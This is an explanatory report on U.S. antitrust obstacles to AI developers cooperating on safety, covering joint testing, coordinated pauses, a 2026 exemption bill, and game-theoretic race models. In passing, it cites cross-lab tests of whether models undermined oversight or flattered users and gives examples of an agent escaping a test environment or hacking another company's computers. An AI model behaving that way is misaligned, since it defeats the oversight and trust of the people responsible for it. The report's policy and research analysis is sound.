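When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only released ones. Felstead suggests the companies may have feared that going further would attract regulators' attention. Testing an unreleased model shows a rival what the model can do and roughly when it will go on sale. A developer that finds its rival is six months behind may feel free to delay its own launch or charge more, so customers can lose even if the companies never discuss prices.

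The joint-research statute is most useful here because it covers experiments and prototype testing. Developers would be safer if their contract kept launch plans out of the exchange and the engineers who ran the tests had no part in product decisions. Developers would plan the tests well in advance, so they would have time to notify the government and limit their liability.

The bill would replace this partial protection with an exemption and would let companies lend one another computers and staff. But developers often test for covered and uncovered risks at the same time. In the 2025 exercise, the companies tested whether models undermined oversight, which the bill would probably cover, and whether they flattered users or invented facts, which it probably would not. Companies that combined these tests might fail to show an exclusive purpose, so they would have to run them separately.

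### Agreeing to wait

An agreement among competitors not to offer a product is an output restriction, which courts ordinarily treat as per se illegal. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites the Supreme Court's statement of this rule in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised college football. But the Court applied the rule of reason there, because teams in a league have to agree on some things to produce any games. AI developers would find it hard to make the same argument, since each can release a model without the others.

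The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on how developers arrange it. Felstead discusses a scheme by Alaga and Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and notifies the other developers. They then stop work on similar models until the problem is under control. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If they all sign a contract to stop, a court might find the contract per se illegal. Each could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product.

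Developers will want firm commitments, inspections and penalties before they trust one another to pause, but all of these help a claimant prove that an agreement exists. A pause without them carries less antitrust risk but is less likely to last.

Even under the rule of reason, developers might not be able to argue that competition is too dangerous, because the Supreme Court rejected that argument from the engineers' society in 1978. The joint-research statute doesn't help, since it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead points out that companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so Congress could avoid the problem by requiring developers to stop when a model reaches a dangerous threshold.

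Shorter delays raise the same problem. Schnabel and Crane note that an executive order calls for a voluntary 30-day government review of new frontier models before release. A developer that thought the government needed 90 days would give its rivals a two-month lead if it waited alone, but an agreement among all of them to wait might be illegal. The bill would allow that agreement if the developers notified the Justice Department first and could link the delay to a covered risk.

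### Progress in Congress

Supporters began with amendments, including one that Representative Bob Latta proposed to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June 2026, probably for the annual defence bill. It would have required companies to notify both the FTC and the Attorney General before a joint delay. On July 13, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks filed a similar amendment to the Senate's defence bill that required notice only to the Attorney General, according to the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026). Filing only made the amendment available for a later vote, and the next day Senate Democrats blocked the whole defence bill because of the war with Iran, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* reports.

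On July 23, Schiff, Banks, Latta and Representative George Whitesides introduced the exemption as a separate bill in both chambers. They also broadened the delay provision to explicitly cover agreements to delay. The July amendment had covered exchanges of information and assistance for coordinating a delay. The American Institute of Physics page *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists nine cosponsors from both parties for the House version. The Senate version went to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026).

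The exemption could still pass as part of the defence bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two versions that existed by mid-October, one passed by the full House and the other approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee. Congress had not enacted a final version by early December, and it was unclear whether that version would include the exemption.

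### The case for an exemption

The sponsors present the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese copying. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a one-page summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, cites Anthropic's discovery that Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The sponsors argue that developers notice these attacks first but hesitate to coordinate a response with competitors.

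The sponsors' summary of what companies could do mentions sharing threat information and assistance but not the bill's most contested provision, which would allow joint delays of releases or training. The sponsors also say companies must notify the Justice Department before any coordinated action, although the bill requires notice only for delays and other limits.

Schnabel and Crane developed an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors. They argue in Just Security that company lawyers can't quickly approve contact between researchers because so much depends on the facts of each case. Existing ways to get the government's opinion in advance often take months, and small companies can least afford the legal work.

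They also argue that if several American developers have equally capable models, one developer achieves little by limiting early access to its own, because a Chinese lab can copy another developer's model. The limit would work only if the developers adopted it jointly, and that could look like an illegal output restriction.

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified to Congress that members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify copying, and had "not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns.

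Felstead wants narrower protection for pauses than the bill offers. One of Felstead's proposals would amend the joint-research statute to allow output restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, under a process that is transparent, time-limited and open to review. The bill's delay provision has no time limit, and its notices are secret.

### Guidance instead

Most of the antitrust experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel opposed an exemption but said they would welcome guidance from the agencies. One argued that agencies can change or withdraw guidance as technology develops, while Congress might write rules that soon become obsolete. Others suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a specific plan. One panellist thought a standards body could address safety under existing law. Another wanted the government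 to regulate frontier models in advance, arguing that developers had already shown that their incentives did not keep the public safe.

Schnabel and Crane point out that guidance would not bind private claimants or state governments. It would probably be enough for failure reports and well-designed joint tests, because a claimant would struggle to show harm. It would do much less for a pause, because a customer could still sue for triple damages. Agencies can also withdraw guidance easily, as they did with the 2000 guidelines, which they withdrew without replacing, and this gives companies less security.

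### Doubts about the companies' motives

In September, Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had questioned the sincerity of AI developers that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so that they can agree to limit development.

The two requests can be consistent. A company that can't get a law binding everyone may settle for an agreement with its main rivals. But the members would set the agreement's terms, including how long to wait and which capabilities to hold back, and they could do so in ways that protect their existing products. American and German carmakers have faced cases over agreements to hold back cleaner technology.

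Ferguson's criticism applies much less to failure reports, and as a commissioner he opposed withdrawing the 2000 guidelines. The Trump administration also promised in April to help companies coordinate against copying.

Hanley and Rao go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) and call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. They propose a way to structure safety talks until the US government provides better leadership.

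### What the developers want

The developers' positions differ. Google supports the bill. Anthropic has said that clearer antitrust rules would help determine whether and how developers can collaborate on safety standards. It has also said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Anthropic thinks a pause would need well-funded developers in several countries to take part, under agreed rules on what starts it, what ends it and who decides. An American antitrust exemption would not protect such an agreement from competition law elsewhere, including the European Union's.

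OpenAI says it needs no antitrust waiver. Yet Schnabel and Crane list it among the developers whose past calls for government action suggested that antitrust concerns were a barrier to cooperation. In its charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start assisting it, if the project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI could stop competing without an agreement, but Felstead thinks assisting the other project would probably require one, and that the agreement might break antitrust law.

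### Pacing and the Buist suit

People in the industry call deliberately limiting the speed of AI development "pacing". Pacing was the subject of the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* and of a September essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. On September 18, the plaintiff in the Buist suit went to court alleging a pact to slow development.

Companies that publicly favour slowing down, or that slow down separately in the hope that others will follow, have not made an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), claimants have had to allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour. But an offer to stop if others stop is riskier than a general opinion, because a claimant could argue that rivals accepted it by stopping.

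The Buist allegation makes the fear of private lawsuits more concrete, although it is not evidence that developers made a pact. Agency guidance could not have prevented the suit, and the bill's delay provision would protect only companies that had notified the Justice Department before they acted.

### Legal fear or rivalry

Schnabel and Crane consider antitrust fears a central reason that developers don't cooperate more, but they accept that competition and personal rivalries may also discourage cooperation. How much an exemption would achieve depends on whether antitrust fears matter more than these other causes.

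Suppose a developer that reported its failures would gain 3 from the warnings it received in return, lose 2 because its rivals would learn from its mistakes, and lose another 2 from the legal risk. It would stay silent, but it would report its failures if an exemption removed the legal risk. If it lost 4 instead of 2 from its rivals' gains, it would stay silent even with the exemption. In both cases, its lawyers could truthfully say that antitrust law worried them, so their concern does not show whether an exemption would change the developer's decision.

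Much of the evidence that companies fear antitrust liability comes from people with a stake in the dispute. A company would rather blame the law than admit that it doesn't want to help a competitor, and the Forum could do more if Congress passed an exemption. Schnabel and Crane also cite employees of leading developers who say off the record that company lawyers are a main obstacle. These employees probably know what their lawyers told them, but not whether executives would have approved the exchange if the lawyers hadn't objected.

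Chinese copying is a better test than most safety problems of whether antitrust fears prevent cooperation, because it hurts all the leading American developers and rivalry gives them little reason not to work together against it. Meserole's testimony that they haven't discussed countermeasures therefore suggests legal fear. It isn't conclusive, since a company might have to share customer data or turn away paying users, and might prefer its rivals to do so first.

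However, legal uncertainty evidently didn't prevent modest cooperation in 2025. The agencies' withdrawal of their guidelines in December 2024 should have made company lawyers more cautious, but the Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement three months later, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer. There might have been more cooperation with the guidelines in place.

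Developers can take some safety steps without an agreement with rivals. They can publish their failures, as OpenAI and Anthropic did after the July 2026 incident. A developer that keeps a failure secret may be protecting its reputation or trade secrets, or trying not to help attackers. In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked developers to stop large training runs for six months. Any of them could have paused alone, but none did. They clearly didn't want to fall behind, but this doesn't show whether they would have paused together.

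Companies could produce better evidence by recording each exchange their researchers propose and whether lawyers or business managers stopped it. They could also ask the Justice Department for a business review of a standing plan for joint tests. A wait of several months would matter less for such a plan than for an urgent warning. If the department says it will not challenge the plan and the companies still don't carry it out, antitrust law is probably not the main obstacle.

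If the bill passes, researchers could compare how many reports developers send one another about the risks it covers and about those it doesn't. Suppose the number is now 20 a year for each group. If reports about covered risks rose to 60 and reports about other risks rose to 25, fear of antitrust liability had probably been suppressing many reports about covered risks. If both rose to 25, the exemption had made little difference. Researchers could make this comparison only if the Forum published the counts.

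## Whether shared safety knowledge makes an AI race safer

Sharing more safety knowledge would not necessarily make developers' systems safer, because a developer with better safeguards may build or release more dangerous models. Economists call this risk compensation. For example, a driver with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely.

The effect of sharing depends on what developers share. A new method, such as a better test for dangerous behaviour, can make systems safer. When a developer reports a failure, such as an agent's escape from a test environment, rivals learn that something they rely on may not work. When developers share how advanced they are, the others learn whether they are ahead or behind. One message can have several of these effects. For example, news that an agent broke into another company's computers is a warning, but it also shows how good the agent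 is at hacking.

### A developer that sets its own speed

The following illustration is invented and uses no data. A developer chooses a speed, v. The probability of a disaster is v/k, where k is the developer's safety knowledge. The developer earns v if there is no disaster and nothing if there is one, so it expects

v(1 − v/k)

The developer's expected earnings are highest when its speed v is k/2. The probability of a disaster is then 1/2, however large k is. With k at 10, the developer chooses a speed of 5 and expects to earn 2.5. If a rival's research doubles k to 20, the developer doubles its speed to 10 and expects to earn 5, while bystanders face the same risk as before.

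If an agreement or a rule fixed the speed at 5, doubling k would halve the risk, from 50% to 25%. A technical limit has a similar effect. If the developer can't go faster than 8, the risk starts to fall once k passes 16. A rule would be legally safer than an agreement, since an agreement to delay might break antitrust law.

The extra speed exactly cancels the benefit only because of the formula chosen. The example also leaves out competitors, who might push the developer to go faster than it would alone.

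### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. When e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

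Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, and one is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.2, which would give that team almost a 20% chance of success instead of nothing. To prevent this, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.3, and the race ends in disaster 70% of the time. A leader that was ahead by 1 or more could be completely safe without being overtaken.

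The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two teams with an enmity of 1. When μ is high, the outcome depends more on capability and less on cutting corners.

| μ | Disaster risk if teams know nobody's capability, even their own | If each team knows only its own | If both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, so the danger is greatest when both teams are weak. If the teams know each other's capabilities, two strong teams will also cut corners when their capabilities are close. Disclosure can still help when teams mind losing less. With enmity (how much a team minds losing) at 0.5 and μ at 1, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each also knows the other's.

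These results assume that teams choose their safety level once and that the highest score always wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster harms every team equally.

### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model a race between two states in which luck affects who wins. A parameter called decisiveness determines how much a higher score improves a state's chances. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 65% chance when it is 6.

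In the paper's main example, making capabilities public lowers the risk of disaster if decisiveness is below about 6 and raises it above that. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, but states that discover they are close cut corners on safety. The second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is high enough that a small lead is likely to settle the race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with two Cold War cases, which show how the model might apply but don't test it. In the late 1950s, the U.S. Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But when the Soviet Union openly demonstrated its progress by launching the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States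 sped up its own satellite programme.

A Lawfare article argues that AI competition has no finish line and that rivals quickly copy one another's advances. If so, a small lead gives little lasting advantage, and disclosing capabilities should be safer than Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests.

Disclosure can also help developers go slower. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Each can go slowly for as long as its rival does, but a firm that keeps its newest models secret can build a lead before the other notices. When the risk of disaster is in a middle range, the firms can sustain a safe pace only if each sees the other's progress after a short enough delay. An outside evaluator working inside both companies could shorten that delay.

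Learning sooner that a rival has stopped does not always help, however. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can stop developing but can't restart. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, and both know they are rational, they will stop by a definite point, but if the news travels slowly, they may never stop. Yet when a firm is moderately confident that its rival is willing to stop, faster news can make the firm more tempted to let its rival stop first.

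The paper quotes Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." A developer that takes that position needs to know what its competitors are doing.

### Safer methods

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, better safety methods lower the risk, unlike in the illustration. Suppose a shared method halves the speed a team loses by being safe, so that its score is c − s/2. This has the same effect as doubling μ. If μ starts at 1 and each team knows both teams' capabilities, the risk falls from 67% to 42%.

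The two models differ in how a new method changes the reward for cutting corners. In the illustration, a developer that accepts an extra 10 percentage points of risk gains more speed when k is higher. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gains less by cutting corners when safety takes less time. Shortening a safety test from a month to a day fits their model, because a developer that skips the test then saves only a day. A containment method that lets a developer run a more capable AI system at the same risk is closer to the illustration.

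Some safety methods also improve the product. A model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* similarly argued that teams need some safety for their AI to work well in the real world. Developers have good reason to adopt such methods even in a race, but also more reason to keep them from competitors.

In the preliminary paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk. In their model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology without risk.

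In one of the paper's examples, one state is a step ahead, and losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster. Deploying the weaker version carries a 5% risk each time. The table's last column is calculated from the model's rules, using the safest equilibrium in each case.

| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
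| 25% | Both wait, and deploy weaker versions if they draw level | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys a weaker version and the other waits, but both deploy their most powerful versions if they draw level | 9% |
| 15% | Both always deploy their most powerful versions | 16% |
| 6% | Both always deploy their most powerful versions | 6% |

Cutting the risk of the most powerful version from 25% to 15% quadruples the overall risk, because the states no longer hold back from deploying it. Once they deploy it, further safety improvements lower the overall risk, but at 6% it is still higher than it was at the start.

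Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety advance until it is large enough to reduce the danger substantially. They don't recommend secrecy in general. Bitter rivals may already be deploying their most dangerous versions, and then even a small improvement helps. A capable state that is behind may also become more careful if it catches up, because it can then compete while taking less risk.

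Faster progress on safety can also encourage restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and firms risk disaster only while the more advanced firm is above it. Suppose a firm working at full speed raises its own profit by 40% a year and lowers its rival's by 20% a year, and the risk of disaster above the threshold is 9% a year.

Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that firms can't sustain a safe pace if safety advances at half their top speed. If safety advances at 80% of that speed, a safe pace is an equilibrium and an all-out race is not. The firms give up less growth by waiting for safety to catch up when safety advances quickly. The model assumes that progress on safety doesn't depend on what the firms do, so it leaves out the possibility that sharing results without joint spending would weaken their incentive to do safety research.

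A developer could also share knowledge on condition that the recipient shows restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a leader that shares other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement.

### Reports of failures

A failure report can make developers slow down by showing that they were overconfident. In the illustration, suppose k is really 10 but the developer thinks it is 15. The developer chooses a speed of 7.5, so the real risk is 75%. If a rival's failure reveals the true value of k, the developer slows down to 5, which lowers the risk to 50% and raises its expected earnings from about 1.9 to 2.5.

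Accurate information can increase risk when a developer is too cautious. If k were 10 but the developer thought it was 6, it would choose a speed of 3 and face a 30% risk. After learning the true value, it would speed up and face a 50% risk. News that a rival's tests went well could therefore increase risk. So could a pool that passes on few failures, if its members wrongly take the small number as a sign of safety.

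The events of July 2026 suggest that overconfidence is a real problem. Anthropic had missed incidents that it found only after OpenAI disclosed its own, and OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold. These responses are some evidence that failures can make developers more careful, although a public scandal puts more pressure on a company than a confidential warning would.

Firms may also wait to learn from their rivals' failures. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competition can make firms deploy AI too early to gain an advantage, or delay so that they can free-ride on rivals' experiments. They judged both problems against the timing that would maximise the firms' joint profit, so a delay that costs the firms money could still benefit bystanders. Firms are more likely to deploy too early when their technologies are more closely correlated,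 so sharing methods could encourage early deployment if it makes their systems more alike.

### When developers also suffer

A disaster would probably cost a developer more than the earnings counted in the illustration. Suppose it also causes the developer a loss of 4. With k at 10, the developer slows from 5 to 3, and the risk falls from 50% to 30%. If k then doubles to 20, the developer speeds up to 8, and the risk rises to 40%. Sharing safety knowledge now increases the risk instead of leaving it unchanged, because the loss matters less to the developer as its possible earnings grow.

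Models of races differ on how much the fear of disaster restrains competitors. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep to a safe pace without a contract because a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier still if the firms cared about harm to society. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, players race however large the catastrophe would be. A developer that expects its rival to go ahead may see little point in stopping, since a disaster caused by the rival would harm it too.

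*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, splitting the same resources among more firms leads them to spend a larger share on speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off on average.

### Evidence from experiments

The percentages in these models follow from their assumptions and do not measure the danger of any real AI project. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is limited evidence on how well these work in the long term. Direct evidence of risk compensation would have to come from developers' decisions. For example, if a shared test cut checking time from 30 days to ten, researchers could see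 whether developers used the other 20 days for more checks or released their models sooner.

Some evidence comes from a simple game in which players act as AI companies. In each round, a company chooses safe development, which moves it forward by 1, or unsafe development, which moves it forward by 1.5 but makes it more likely to lose everything at the end. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the company ahead at the end wins a prize.

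*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. This suggests that telling a developer it is behind could be dangerous. But the researchers found this pattern in an exploratory analysis. They also varied only the maximum risk, so the experiment can't show whether hiding players' positions would have reduced unsafe choices. In the experiment, an unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

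*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) ran the game with language models and found that the models followed more extreme strategies than people did. Neither group, playing a short game, faces the same pressures as company executives, who have investors, regulators and a reputation to consider.
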